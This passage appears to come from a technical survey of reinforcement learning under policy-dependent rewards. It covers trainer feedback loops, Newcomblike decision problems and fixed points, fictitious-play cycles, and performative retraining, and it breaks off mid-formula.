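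No published study appears to document this whole sequence, so it remains an inference. The closest test gives little support for the trainer's part in it. When Ho and colleagues ran an experiment with dogs that actually learned, people did not cut their praise for correct steps more when the dog was exploiting it. Two more experiments, one with dogs that made no random tries and one with a virtual child, gave the same result. But each training day ended after at most ten steps, so the circling had little time to become obvious.

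Knox and Stone's maze experiment offers some evidence that trainers adapt to the learner. In the version that ended at the goal, most trainers of learners with discount factors of 0.99 or 1 gave more punishment than reward, unlike trainers of short-sighted learners. One person training a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 reported that the robot barely responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. The experiment doesn't show that this adaptation makes a learner switch back and forth.

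The learner that mostly updated nearby cells also relapsed under live training. When the task ended at the goal, 7 of the 9 learners that had completed an early episode in the fewest possible steps later got worse, compared with 4 of 11 when the task continued. The difference was marginally significant (p = 0.09). Knox and Stone suspect that trainers gave more reward after a perfect run, which would make loops more attractive. They do not trace individual relapses to changes in feedback, so the relapses could also have come from ordinary learning errors.

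### Telling a loop from policy oscillation

The dog's route alone is not enough to tell the two apart, but a record of its actions and scores helps, as do a few changes to the learner.

| Check | Circling under one policy | Switching between policies |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all learning | The circling continues | The learner keeps whichever policy it had |
| Compare its choices on repeated visits to one tile | The preferred action stays the same | The preferred action changes |
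| Add up the feedback for one lap | The total is positive | The total need not be positive |
| Lower the discount factor | The circling often stops | The switching can continue |
| Keep the feedback for each action fixed | The circling continues | Switching caused by changing feedback stops |

The second check should leave out the learner's random tries. The fourth check distinguishes the dog from the delivery cart, which kept alternating between exits even with a discount factor of 0.

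If a trainer repeatedly breaks a loop and then restores the praise, the record will show the dog making the same choice at each tile for several laps, then changing its choices after the feedback changes. A learner that only circles will turn back at the same tile even when the trainer changes nothing.

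## Death in Damascus: a choice that gets worse once it is settled on

The circling dog and its trainer could not settle down, because each behavior led to feedback that favored the other. Philosophers have a puzzle with the same structure. Death will come for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if Death is in the same city. He is good at predicting people and has already picked the city where he expects you to be. Once you settle on either city, the other looks better.

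Bell and colleagues turned this puzzle into a learning problem. They used it, along with several others, to work out what value-based learners do when rewards depend on the policy.

### Rewards that take the policy as an input

A Newcomblike decision process is a Markov decision process in which the rewards and the rule for moving between states also depend on the learner's whole policy. Both are defined even for actions the policy never takes, so we can ask what an untried action would have earned. A trainer's feedback f(s,a,π) is the case where only the reward depends on the policy. Unlike game theory, the model doesn't usually assume that the other side responds in its own best interest, which suits trainers because their standards may shift for no good reason.

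Most of the examples have a single state, and the learner ignores the future (γ = 0). In Death in Damascus, surviving earns 10 and dying earns 0. Death knows the learner's policy but not its actual choice, so he draws his own city with the same probabilities. If the learner goes to Damascus with probability p, the average rewards are

q(Damascus) = 10(1 − p) and q(Aleppo) = 10p.

The policy as a whole earns 20p(1 − p), which peaks at 5 when p = 1/2. The best policy must therefore be random, whereas a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic.

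### One full swing

An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 goes to the city with the higher estimate 90% of the time. Going there earns 1 on average, and going to the other city earns 9, whichever city has the higher estimate. The table shows a learner with a learning rate of 0.1 and starting estimates of 2.5 for Damascus and 2 for Aleppo. The updates use average rewards to leave out luck.

| Day | Habit | Goes to | Average reward | Estimate for Damascus | Estimate for Aleppo |
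|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Damascus | Damascus | 1 | 2.35 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Damascus | Damascus | 1 | 2.22 | 2.00 |
| 3 | Damascus | Aleppo (a try) | 9 | 2.22 | 2.70 |
| 4 | Aleppo | Aleppo | 1 | 2.22 | 2.53 |
| 5 | Aleppo | Aleppo | 1 | 2.22 | 2.38 |
| 6 | Aleppo | Aleppo | 1 | 2.22 | 2.24 |
| 7 | Aleppo | Aleppo | 1 | 2.22 | 2.12 |

On day 8 the learner goes back to Damascus. Trying Aleppo on day 3 gave it correct information, since Aleppo was worth 9 that day, but the value dropped once the learner made a habit of going there.

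Random tries solved the delivery cart's problem because trying the middle exit showed that it was worse than going right. Here each try of the other city shows that it is better, so exploring more only makes the learner switch more often. The learner survives about 18% of the time, compared with 50% for one that tosses a coin every morning.

### What a learner can settle on

The coin toss is the only fixed point. At p = 1/2 the learner earns 5 in either city, so it has no reason to prefer one, while at any other p it should always go to the city it visits less. Philosophers would call the coin toss ratifiable. *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (Halpern, 2018) quotes Richard Jeffrey's original idea of choosing what would be best for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen".

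A value-based learner that converges must end at a fixed point, provided that its choices become greedy in the limit and its estimates become accurate. Bell and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose the learner converges to a policy that still takes action a with positive probability, although action b is worth 3 more under that policy. Eventually every estimate stays within 1 of the true value, so b's estimate exceeds a's by at least 1. Because the learner becomes greedy, its probability of taking a must then fall to zero, which contradicts the assumption that it converges to a policy that takes a.

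The condition on accuracy holds for Q-learning and two closely related algorithms if the rewards vary continuously with the policy, the learner tries every action infinitely often, and the learning rates are suitable. A learner's record mixes rewards from many different policies, but if the policy converges, the recent policies are all nearly the same, and the older rewards count for less and less.

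A learner that stops exploring has to meet only a weaker condition, which is that the actions it still takes are equally good. An action it has given up could be better without the learner ever finding out. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, even "always Damascus". Such a learner might look stable to a trainer because it has stopped trying anything else.

### Why a fixed point exists

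For Death in Damascus, we can find the fixed point by drawing a graph with the current p on the horizontal axis and the best reply to it on the vertical axis. The best reply is p = 1 when the current p is below 1/2, and p = 0 when it is above. At exactly 1/2, every mixture is a best reply, so a vertical line joins the two levels. The diagonal, where the best reply equals the current policy, must cross this line, and they cross at the fixed point, p = 1/2.

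Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to any number of actions. Halpern spells out the steps for a single decision:

- The set of policies is closed and bounded, and any mixture of two policies is again a policy.
- Every policy has at least one best reply, and a mixture of best replies is also a best reply.
- If a series of policies approaches π, and their best replies approach some policy β, then β is a best reply to π.

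Under these conditions, some policy must be a best reply to itself. The last condition requires rewards to vary continuously with the policy.

Halpern also shows what can go wrong without it. A predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, he expects you not to choose. Tossing a coin is again the only ratifiable choice. Now suppose he puts the money in the red box whenever he expects you to randomize at all. Then no fixed point is left, because the money is in the blue box if you always choose red, and in any other case it is in the red box and you would do better to always choose red.

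Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic, because someone who can't read a policy's exact probabilities can still estimate them from its behavior, and such estimates change smoothly. Human trainers have to estimate the probabilities this way. A trainer who treats "usually does it" and "always does it" as entirely different could still violate continuity. Without continuity, a fixed point is no longer guaranteed, but there may still be one. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the baseline jumped whenever the habit changed, yet always taking A was a fixed point.

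### Bad fixed points, and several at once

The model takes its name from Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if he expects you to take it alone. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whether or not he has filled the opaque one, yet people who take only the opaque box tend to end up richer.

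Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem has the same payoffs as the simplified self-driving car example, with taking both boxes in place of yielding. Taking both boxes is therefore the only fixed point, although it earns half as much as always taking one box.

The loss can be much larger. In another of their examples, the learner takes the first of two actions with probability p. The first action earns 1 − 100(p − 1/2)², and the second always earns 1 less. The first action is better for every p, so the only fixed point is to always take it, which earns −24. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5.

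A simulation suggests that ordinary learners do end up in such situations. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built an environment called Tempting Button, in which a quarter of the rooms have a button. Pushing it earns +1 and leaving it alone earns −1. In a room without a button, the environment simulates the learner to see whether it would have pushed one. The learner gets −1 if it would have and +1 if it wouldn't, whatever it actually does.

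Never pushing gets an average reward of 0.5 per room, and always pushing gets −0.5. But in any room that has a button, pushing is better by 2, so always pushing is the only fixed point. After 100,000 steps, Q-learning had averaged −0.45 per step, about what it would get by pushing 95% of the buttons. Three methods that use neural networks averaged between −0.24 and −0.50. The best was PPO, a policy-gradient method, but its average was still closer to that of always pushing.

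Some problems have several fixed points. In the coordination game, the learner plays with an opponent who draws an action from the learner's own policy. They earn 2 each if both choose a, 1 each if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the policy chooses a with probability p, then a is worth 2p and b is worth 1 − p. The fixed points are always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3, with expected payoffs to the learner of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively.

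The mixture is unstable. If p rises slightly above 1/3, a becomes the better action, and a learner that responds by choosing a more often makes it better still. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both stable, so early luck can decide whether the learner ends up earning 2 or 1. Someone who runs the training once and gets b sees a learner that has converged and resists small disturbances, but can't tell from that run that it could have earned twice as much.

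### Cooling a softmax learner

A softmax learner can mix evenly, which an ε-greedy learner can't, so it might converge in Death in Damascus. To end up greedy, it must lower its temperature τ toward zero as it learns. It can still converge to a mixture if its estimates draw together as τ falls. For example, it keeps taking one action twice as often as another if the gap between their estimates stays at 0.69τ.

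Bell and colleagues tested this with an asymmetric version of the puzzle, in which meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5. If x is the probability of going to Aleppo, then

q(Aleppo) = 5x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 5x and q(Damascus) = 10x.

The two are equal at x = 2/3, which is the only fixed point and also the best policy, earning about 6.67. The researchers chose this version because a high-temperature softmax learner takes both actions about equally often anyway, which would look like success in the original puzzle.

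The temperature at step n was n^(−c), so a larger c means faster cooling. A run counted as successful if the estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 steps, which separates the fixed point from a learner that always goes to Aleppo and earns 5. With slow enough cooling, the learner converged reliably. As cooling got faster, the success rate fell, with a kink in the curve at c = 0.5. The kink kept appearing across 20,000 simulations for each of many values of c, and 510,000 for each value tested between 0.5 and 0.55.

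Sampling noise is a plausible explanation for the kink. The error in an average of n rewards shrinks roughly as n^(−0.5), and its effect on a softmax learner depends on its size relative to the temperature. Chance differences between the estimates therefore matter less over time if c is below 0.5, because the temperature then falls more slowly than the error, and more over time if c is above 0.5. Suppose the two estimates differ by 0.1 after 5,000 steps. At c = 0.3 the temperature is 0.078, and the learner divides its trips about 78 to 22. At c = 0.5 the temperature is 0.014, and the learner goes to the leading city 99.9% of the time, so it collects almost no evidence about the other one.

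Slow cooling doesn't always work. Bell and colleagues constructed a counterexample, the Repellor Problem, with three actions. Close to an even mixture, the average reward for action i is approximately

π(i + 1) + 5.1π(i),

where action 1 follows action 3. The second term rewards the learner for whatever it already does most. If its probabilities are 36%, 32% and 32%, the full formula gives average rewards of about 2.03, 1.84 and 1.88, so the leading action is also the best one, and the learner takes it even more. When any probability is below 1/4, the second term disappears. Each action then earns only the probability of the next one, so whichever action the learner settles on, another is better.

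The even mixture is the only fixed point, but the learner's updates push it away from there. Bell and colleagues prove that the policy of a cooling softmax learner almost surely does not converge if the learner explores infinitely often and uses the same learning rate for every action. A constant high temperature would keep the learner near the even mixture. Linearizing the average updates suggests that this mixture is stable above a temperature of about 1.5, because the learner then responds too weakly for a small lead to grow. Below that temperature, small leads grow, and a learner must cool past this point to become greedy.

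This result limits what we can expect from softmax learners in general. With advantage feedback and two actions, a softmax learner could settle because practicing an action more never made it look better relative to the other. A trainer who comes to prefer whatever the learner does most could make an action look better the more it is practiced.

### Swings that get longer

The Repellor Problem is artificial, but Bell and colleagues suspect that much simpler problems have the same effect. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, a win earns 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent samples its action from the learner's own policy. The only fixed point is to play each action a third of the time, which earns −3 per round on average. A learner that always plays rock draws every round and earns 0, but it isn't at a fixed point, because paper would earn 1. So a learner that keeps switching, playing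 only one action for a while and then only another, can earn more than one that converges.

The researchers ran an ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 five times. It estimated each action's value as the average of all past rewards for that action. It switched between rock, paper and scissors, and tended to stay with each action longer than with the previous one. They also ran a softmax learner five times, with a temperature of 1/log t at step t, and it didn't settle either. From these runs and from plots of the average direction of learning, they conjecture, but have not proved, that slowly cooling softmax learners never converge in this game, and that for ε-greedy learners even the share of rounds spent on each action never settles.

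The swings lengthen because an average over a longer history takes longer to change. If an action has averaged −5 over 100 tries, it takes 500 tries at +1 to bring the average up to 0. After 1,000 tries at −5, it takes 5,000. With a constant learning rate, both recoveries would take the same time, because old rewards lose weight at a fixed rate.

A longer history doesn't by itself stop the shares from settling. In fictitious play, a method from game theory, each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, analyzes this method in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a loss scores −1. When ties go to the action listed first, runs of the same action last 1, 3, 5, 7, … rounds. After 100 runs, the players have played 10,000 rounds and the latest run accounts for only 2% of them,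 so the overall shares approach a third each.

Raising the penalty for a loss to 10 changes this. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) proves that, in a class of games that includes this one, if the mixed equilibrium earns less than a draw, continuous-time fictitious play moves away from it and ends up in a cycle from almost every starting point. Here the equilibrium earns −3.

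The best available payoff on that cycle is always 0, so we can calculate how fast the runs grow. Let r, p and s be the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the history so far. Rock is worth s − 10p and paper is worth r − 10s. When paper replaces rock as the best reply, both must be worth 0, so r, s and p are in the ratio 100 : 10 : 1. When scissors later replaces paper, p, r and s are in that same ratio. Rock's share has fallen by a factor of ten, although nobody has played rock in the meantime, so the history must be ten times as long. Each run therefore makes up about 90% of all the rounds played by the time it ends, and the shares can't settle.

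In 1964, Lloyd Shapley gave the first example of a game in which fictitious play fails to converge. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) confirmed by simulation that, from Shapley's starting point, the runs in which players repeat the same actions grow exponentially longer.

Giving more weight to recent rounds stabilizes the averages. Benaïm and colleagues show that with a constant learning rate, the cycle continues at a steady speed, so the long-run shares converge. These shares are often close to the equilibrium, so an observer who looks only at averages can miss the cycle. In one laboratory market, the average prices people set were very close to equilibrium, but a second analysis of the same data found clear cycles.

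Smoother choices don't necessarily stop the cycling. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) compare a continuous version of fictitious play with the replicator dynamic, in which the probabilities change gradually. They prove that a repeating sequence of choices is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other, and give an efficient test for this stability. Some cycles, those that no player can leave by switching to a better action, are stable whatever the exact payoffs.

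These results make Bell and colleagues' conjectures more believable but don't prove them. The players in these models know, or can work out, what every action would have earned in each round. A Q-learner sees only the reward for the action it took, so it averages each action's rewards over a different set of rounds, often of very unequal size, and its runs need not grow by a factor of ten. For the softmax learner, the linearization used above for the Repellor Problem again gives a stability limit at a temperature of about 1.5, and 1/log t is below that from the second step on. This is a good reason to expect the learner to leave the even mixture, but it doesn't prove that the learner never returns. As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a proof of either conjecture.

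### How often the learner takes each action

Even when a policy never converges, the share of time spent on each action may still converge. Bell and colleagues derive three conditions that these shares must meet. They assume a single state and a learner that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) and gradually stops exploring. Its policy is therefore nearly always close to deterministic, though the action it favors can change.

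1. All actions with a lasting share must earn the same when they are the habit. Otherwise the learner would eventually rank one above another for good.
2. If several actions have a lasting share, then for each of them, some other action must do at least as well while that one is the habit. Otherwise tries would keep confirming the habit, and the learner could stay with it forever.
3. An action whose share falls to zero, although the learner keeps trying it, must have something against it. Either it does no better than the habit in tries made during at least one of the lasting habits, or it earns less than they do once it becomes the habit itself. (The learner must make nearly all these tries during the lasting habits.)

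The asymmetric version of Death in Damascus shows how the conditions work. "Always Aleppo" earns 5 and "always Damascus" earns 0, so by the first condition the two cities can't both have a lasting share. The third condition rules out Damascus as the only lasting habit, because Aleppo is better both as a try and as a habit, so only Aleppo remains. A learner that averages its rewards does settle on Aleppo. A try of Damascus earns about 10 and may make it the new habit, but one or two visits that earn 0 are usually enough to bring its average back below 5. These brief returns to Damascus become rarer as the tries do. The learner ends up earning about 5, although the fixed point would earn 6.67.

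In the original, symmetric puzzle, a learner that averages its rewards ends up spending half its days in each city, just as it would at the fixed point. But it stays in each city for stretches that Death can predict, so it almost always dies when it explores little. The overall share of days spent in each city therefore doesn't show whether the learner has found the fixed point.

Now consider the trainer who withdraws praise from whatever is habitual, giving 1 − π(A) for A and 0.4(1 − π(B)) for B. An ε-greedy learner can't hold the 5/7 mixture that balances the two, so its policy keeps switching. All three conditions still allow its shares to settle:

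| | Feedback for A | Feedback for B |
|---|---|---|
| A is the habit | 0 | 0.4 |
| B is the habit | 1 | 0 |

Each action earns 0 when it is the learner's habit, while the other action would earn more. By the third condition, neither action's share can therefore fall to zero. If the shares settle, the learner must keep taking the wrong action for a lasting fraction of the time.

The conditions don't determine how often the learner takes each action, but we can work it out for a learner that averages all its feedback. The learner takes A with probability π(A) and gets 1 − π(A) for it, so A's total feedback grows by π(A)π(B) per step on average. B's grows by 0.4π(B)π(A). A's total is therefore about 2.5 times B's, whatever policies the learner has followed. Each action's average is its total divided by the number of times the learner took it. The two averages are equal when the learner has taken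 A 2.5 times as often as B, or 5/7 of the time. If it has taken A more often than that, A's average is lower, and the learner switches to B.

So the learner takes the right action about 71% of the time after all, but it alternates between periods of taking the right action and periods of taking the wrong one. More training doesn't change the proportions.

With the exact advantage, the result for the same two actions changes. If their shares settle, the learner must spend nearly all its time on A. When A is the habit, A earns 0 and B earns −0.6, so the second condition rules out a lasting mixture. The third condition rules out B as the only lasting habit, because A earns 0.6 when the learner tries it and does no worse than B as a habit.

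The reasoning behind the second condition assumes that the learner keeps trying other actions. The greedy cart never explored, and it split its trips between right and middle forever, even though middle was worse whenever right was the habit.

### Scoring whole policies

All these learners compare individual actions. Bell and colleagues suggest that a learner could instead estimate the reward each whole policy would get. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their program goes through a list of candidate policies, including random ones, calculates the worst average reward each could get given the program's uncertainty, and picks the policy for which this is highest.

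In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor's accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Taking one box is the best policy if the accuracy is above 55%, and taking both is best if it is below. The program chose correctly in both cases. It also found the best policies in the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

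However, the researchers gave the program the full table of rewards and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in these problems. A learner facing a trainer would first have to find out how the feedback responds to its policy, which means trying many policies, each for long enough to see the trainer adjust to it.

Even then, the policy that earns the most feedback may not be the one the trainer wants. With the trainer who withdraws praise, a policy that takes A with probability p earns 1.4p(1 − p) in total, which is highest at p = 1/2. A learner that scored whole policies would take the right action only half the time, compared with 71% for the learner that keeps switching, because taking the wrong action more often keeps the trainer praising the right one. With exact advantages, every policy would get the same score, because a policy's own advantages always average to zero.

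## Repeated retraining when the reward responds to the deployed policy

Most of the learners described so far changed their policy after every few scores, but many systems learn in rounds. Someone deploys a policy, collects data on its performance, trains a new policy until it is the best one for those data, and deploys the new policy. Banks refit their credit models this way, and a company can retrain a language model on scores for the model's own outputs. This loop is slower, but it can still alternate between policies, because each new policy is the best one for the feedback that the previous policy produced.

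Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) built a theory of this loop for predictions in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative when it affects the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) extended the theory in *Performative Reinforcement Learning* to Markov decision processes whose rewards and transitions depend on the deployed policy.

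### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π′; π) be the expected discounted reward of a learner that follows π′ in the environment that π brings about. Mandal and colleagues call π stable if no other policy does better in that environment:

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every π′.

They call π optimal if no other policy does better once its own effect on the environment counts too:

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every π′.

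A stable policy is a ratifiable one, or fixed point. Another policy may still earn more, as with the self-driving cars that always yield. In a one-state example adapted from theirs, a learner takes action a with probability p and action b otherwise. Action a earns 0.5 − 0.2p and action b earns 0.5 + 0.2p. The only stable policy is to always take b, which earns 0.5. Taking action a 25% of the time raises the reward for b to 0.55 and the average reward to 0.525, the highest possible average. Retraining would immediately move the learner away from this optimal policy, because b earns more than a under it.

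### A loop with one number

The earlier trainer, who praises an action less the more often the policy takes it, is a good test case. The feedback for action a is f(a) = q(a)(1 − π(a)), where q(a) is the task reward and π(a) is the policy's probability of taking a. The deployed policy takes A with probability p and B otherwise. During each round, the feedback for each action stays fixed at the value determined by p, and the learner looks for the best new probability p′ given that feedback.

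The learner also pays a penalty for concentrating on one action, (λ/2)(p′² + (1 − p′)²). This is regularization, the addition of a term that favors less extreme solutions, and λ sets its strength. The best choice is then

p′ = 1/2 + (f(A) − f(B)) / 2λ,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Filling in the trainer's scores gives p′ = c − bp, with

c = 1/2 + q(A)/2λ and b = (q(A) + q(B))/2λ.

Let λ = 1. If the task rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, then c = 1 and b = 0.5. If they are 1.4 and 1, then c = b = 1.2.

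| Retrainings so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1, b = 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| c = b = 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.624 | 0.451 | 0.659 |

The first sequence approaches 2/3. The second swings more and more widely around 0.545 until it reaches 1 at the thirteenth retraining, then alternates between 1 and 0. Both have a fixed point at c/(1 + b). Each retraining multiplies the policy's difference from that point by −b, so the policy lands on the other side every time and gets closer only if b is below 1.

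The numerator of b is the trainer's sensitivity, meaning how much the gap between the two scores changes as p goes from 0 to 1. The denominator, 2λ, is the curvature of the learner's objective. A change in the deployed policy changes the slope of the objective, and the same change in slope moves the peak less when the curvature is greater. When λ = 0, the objective is a straight line with its peak at one end, so the learner always takes A or always takes B, and a small change in slope can switch it from one to the other.

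Repeated retraining works much better with exact advantages. With two actions, the gap between their scores is q(A) − q(B) for every p, so b = 0 and a single retraining finds the better action. The same holds with many states, as it did for Q-learning with a frozen policy's advantages. A learner that discards its old data before each round therefore avoids the delivery cart's alternation.

### The threshold for predictions

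Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of the condition on b. Let L be the sensitivity of the data, so that moving the model's parameters by a distance of 1 moves the distribution of outcomes by at most L. Let m be the minimum curvature of the loss, and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. If two different models each go through one retraining, the distance between them changes by a factor of at most Lβ/m. Retraining therefore converges to a single stable model whenever

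L < m/β.

They also give counterexamples in which retraining fails when one of these conditions is missing. With a linear loss, for instance, the model can alternate between −1 and 1 forever for any nonzero L, however small.

Retraining can also fail to converge without oscillating. Suppose the outcome is 1 + Lθ whenever the model predicts θ, and the loss is the squared error, for which m = β. At L = 0.5, retraining settles at a prediction of 2. At L = 1, each retrained prediction is 1 higher than the last, and there is no stable point. The feedback here moves in the same direction as the change in the model, whereas the feedback from the trainer above moves in the opposite direction.

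The threshold guarantees convergence even in the worst case, but particular problems can also converge above it. Perdomo and colleagues used real data on 18,357 people to simulate a bank that scores loan applicants. Applicants could alter three of their ten recorded features to look more creditworthy. Full retraining converged in a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. A version that took one gradient step per round also converged when responses were weak, although none of the tested sensitivities met the theorem's condition for that method.

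### What regularization costs

Regularization adds curvature to the objective, so enough of it can make repeated retraining converge for almost any smooth response. For the trainer with task rewards of 1.4 and 1, raising λ from 1 to 2 gives the update p′ = 0.85 − 0.6p, which converges to 0.53.

With the penalty, the learner converges to a stable point of a different problem. Without it, this trainer's fixed point is at 0.583, where both actions earn the same. At 0.53 the learner still earns 0.125 more for A than for B, and only the penalty stops it from taking A more often. The shift is larger for the trainer with task rewards of 1 and 0. Its fixed point without the penalty is to always take A, but the regularized learner settles at 2/3 and takes the action with reward 0 a third of the time. Even if the scores never responded to the policy and A always earned 0.4 more than B, a learner with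 λ = 2 would take A only 60% of the time.

For tasks with many states, Mandal and colleagues put the penalty on the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the learner takes each action in each state. Written this way, a standard reinforcement learning problem has a linear objective, and the penalty gives it curvature. They prove that retraining converges if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

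where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions.

This can require a very large λ. With ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, fixed transitions and a reward sensitivity of 0.1, λ must exceed about 760,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the penalty would far outweigh the rewards and the learner would optimize almost entirely for spreading out its visits. Mandal and colleagues show that their regularized policy comes close to being stable and optimal for the original problem as the sensitivities approach zero. But their bound on how far it falls short of stability contains a factor of 1/(1 − γ)⁶, which is a million at this discount factor, so the bound is informative only if the environment hardly responds to the policy.

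### A grid world with followers

Their experiments converged with far less regularization. In these experiments, a principal agent steers an actor through a grid to a goal, and several followers can override each move by majority vote. The penalty is 0.01 for an ordinary cell, 0.02 for a slightly worse kind, and 0.5 for a hazard. A follower also incurs a penalty of 0.05 whenever it intervenes. Each follower plans with its own slightly altered map, so it sometimes has reason to disagree with the principal. Each time the principal retrains, the followers respond through a softmax rule, and the principal then retrains in the resulting environment.

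The softmax parameter, which I'll write as k to keep it apart from β above, controls the sensitivity.

If one choice is worth 0.05 more than another, the followers favor it by about 1.6 to 1 when k = 10 and by about 22,000 to 1 when k = 200. When k = 200, a tiny change in the principal's policy can completely reverse their response.

All runs had a discount factor of 0.9 and lasted 1,000 rounds. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the followers responded smoothly but did not converge at k = 200. With k = 10, it converged only when λ was large enough, and a larger λ made it converge faster. A learner that took one gradient step per round converged with small steps and diverged with large ones.

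The researchers then let the principal see only sampled trajectories of up to 100 steps, and repeated each run with 20 random seeds. More trajectories brought the policy into a smaller neighborhood of the stable one. These experiments mainly track how far the policy moves from one round to the next, so they support the claim that regularization produces convergence, but they don't measure how much reward the principal gave up for that convergence.

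### Environments that adjust gradually

The theory so far assumes that the environment adapts fully before the next retraining. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each round's environment depend on both the previous environment and the deployed policy, since users take time to get used to a changed product.

A slow response can stabilize the loop. When the trainer with c = b = 1.2 adapted at once, the learner's policy jumped between 0 and 1. If the trainer's impression of p instead moves only halfway toward the true value in each round, starting from 0, the learner's successive policies are 1, 0.6, 0.54 and 0.546, and they settle at 0.545.

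Waiting for the trainer to catch up before retraining can therefore slow or prevent convergence. If the learner retrains only every third round, it still converges, but its distance from the fixed point shrinks by just 7.5% per retraining. If it retrains only every fourth round, the distance grows and the alternation returns.

Rank and colleagues nevertheless prove a benefit from waiting. Delayed retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds and then trains on data from the last round. It needs fewer retrainings, and its guarantee requires less regularization when the environment responds only weakly to the current policy in any one round. This result is consistent with the example because the theorem also assumes enough regularization for the fully adjusted environment.

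They also propose a mixed method that waits between retrainings but trains on data from all the rounds since the last one, weighting recent rounds more heavily. In their main setting, with three rounds per retraining, the oldest round supplies about 30% of the data and the newest about 37%. They tested the methods in a two-agent version of the grid world, where the second agent moved either 50% or 15% of the way toward its new response in each round. Over 20 trials, the mixed method settled fastest at both speeds. They measured each policy's distance from the average of the last ten policies in the same run, which shows how soon a learner settles but not how good its final policy is.

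### Aiming for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) describes a method that aims for the optimal policy instead of a stable one. The method deploys slightly different versions of the current policy, measures the reward each earns in the environment that results from its deployment, and adjusts the policy toward the versions that earn more.

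The new method and retraining move the policy in opposite directions when the trainer's task rewards are 1 and 0. A policy that takes A with probability p earns a total reward of p(1 − p). At p = 0.8, A scores 0.2 more than B, so retraining without a penalty would raise p. The new method would lower p, because the total reward is 0.1659 at p = 0.79 and only 0.1539 at p = 0.81. It would end at p = 1/2, as would a learner that scores whole policies. The method therefore suits cases where the operator wants the reward itself, such as sales, but not teaching by praise.

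Its guarantee also requires that the environment respond smoothly, that regularization be strong enough to outweigh that response, and that the learner visit every state often enough. The method finds the optimum of the regularized problem rather than the original one. Halving the permitted error requires roughly 16 times as many policy evaluations, each requiring its own deployment. In a brief simulation, the method earned more reward than repeated retraining, whether or not Chen and Huang counted the regularization term.

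### Mixtures of policies

Above the threshold, a single stable model may be very hard to find even when one exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest in a class of fixed-point problems with no known efficient general method. They avoid this difficulty by letting the operator draw a model at random from a collection, called a mixture. The environment responds to the model drawn, and the mixture is stable if, averaged over the draws, no single alternative would have done better on the same data.

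Alternating between two policies doesn't automatically give a stable mixture. The trainer with task rewards of 1.4 and 1 gives 0 to a learner that always takes A and 0 to one that always takes B, so an even mixture of the two earns 0. But a learner that took A under both sets of standards would average 0.7, because A earns 0 when the trainer is used to A and 1.4 when the trainer is used to B.

Farina and Perdomo obtain stable mixtures from no-regret algorithms. Regret is how much more reward the learner would have received from the best fixed choice in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm drives the average regret per round to zero. Apart from sampling noise, that average equals the amount by which the mixture of all the algorithm's past models falls short of stability. No-regret guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing how to score it, so the result holds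 without any assumption about how people respond to predictions.

In one example, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past outcomes gives the predictions 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on, which converge to 1/2.

### When every mixture fails

In reinforcement learning, mixtures solve only part of the problem. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no alternative policy would do better on average in the environments that the mixture's policies bring about. Its global gap is the most that any alternative could gain:

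global gap = 1/(1 − γ) × max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_s d^π′(s) Δ_π(s,π′) ].

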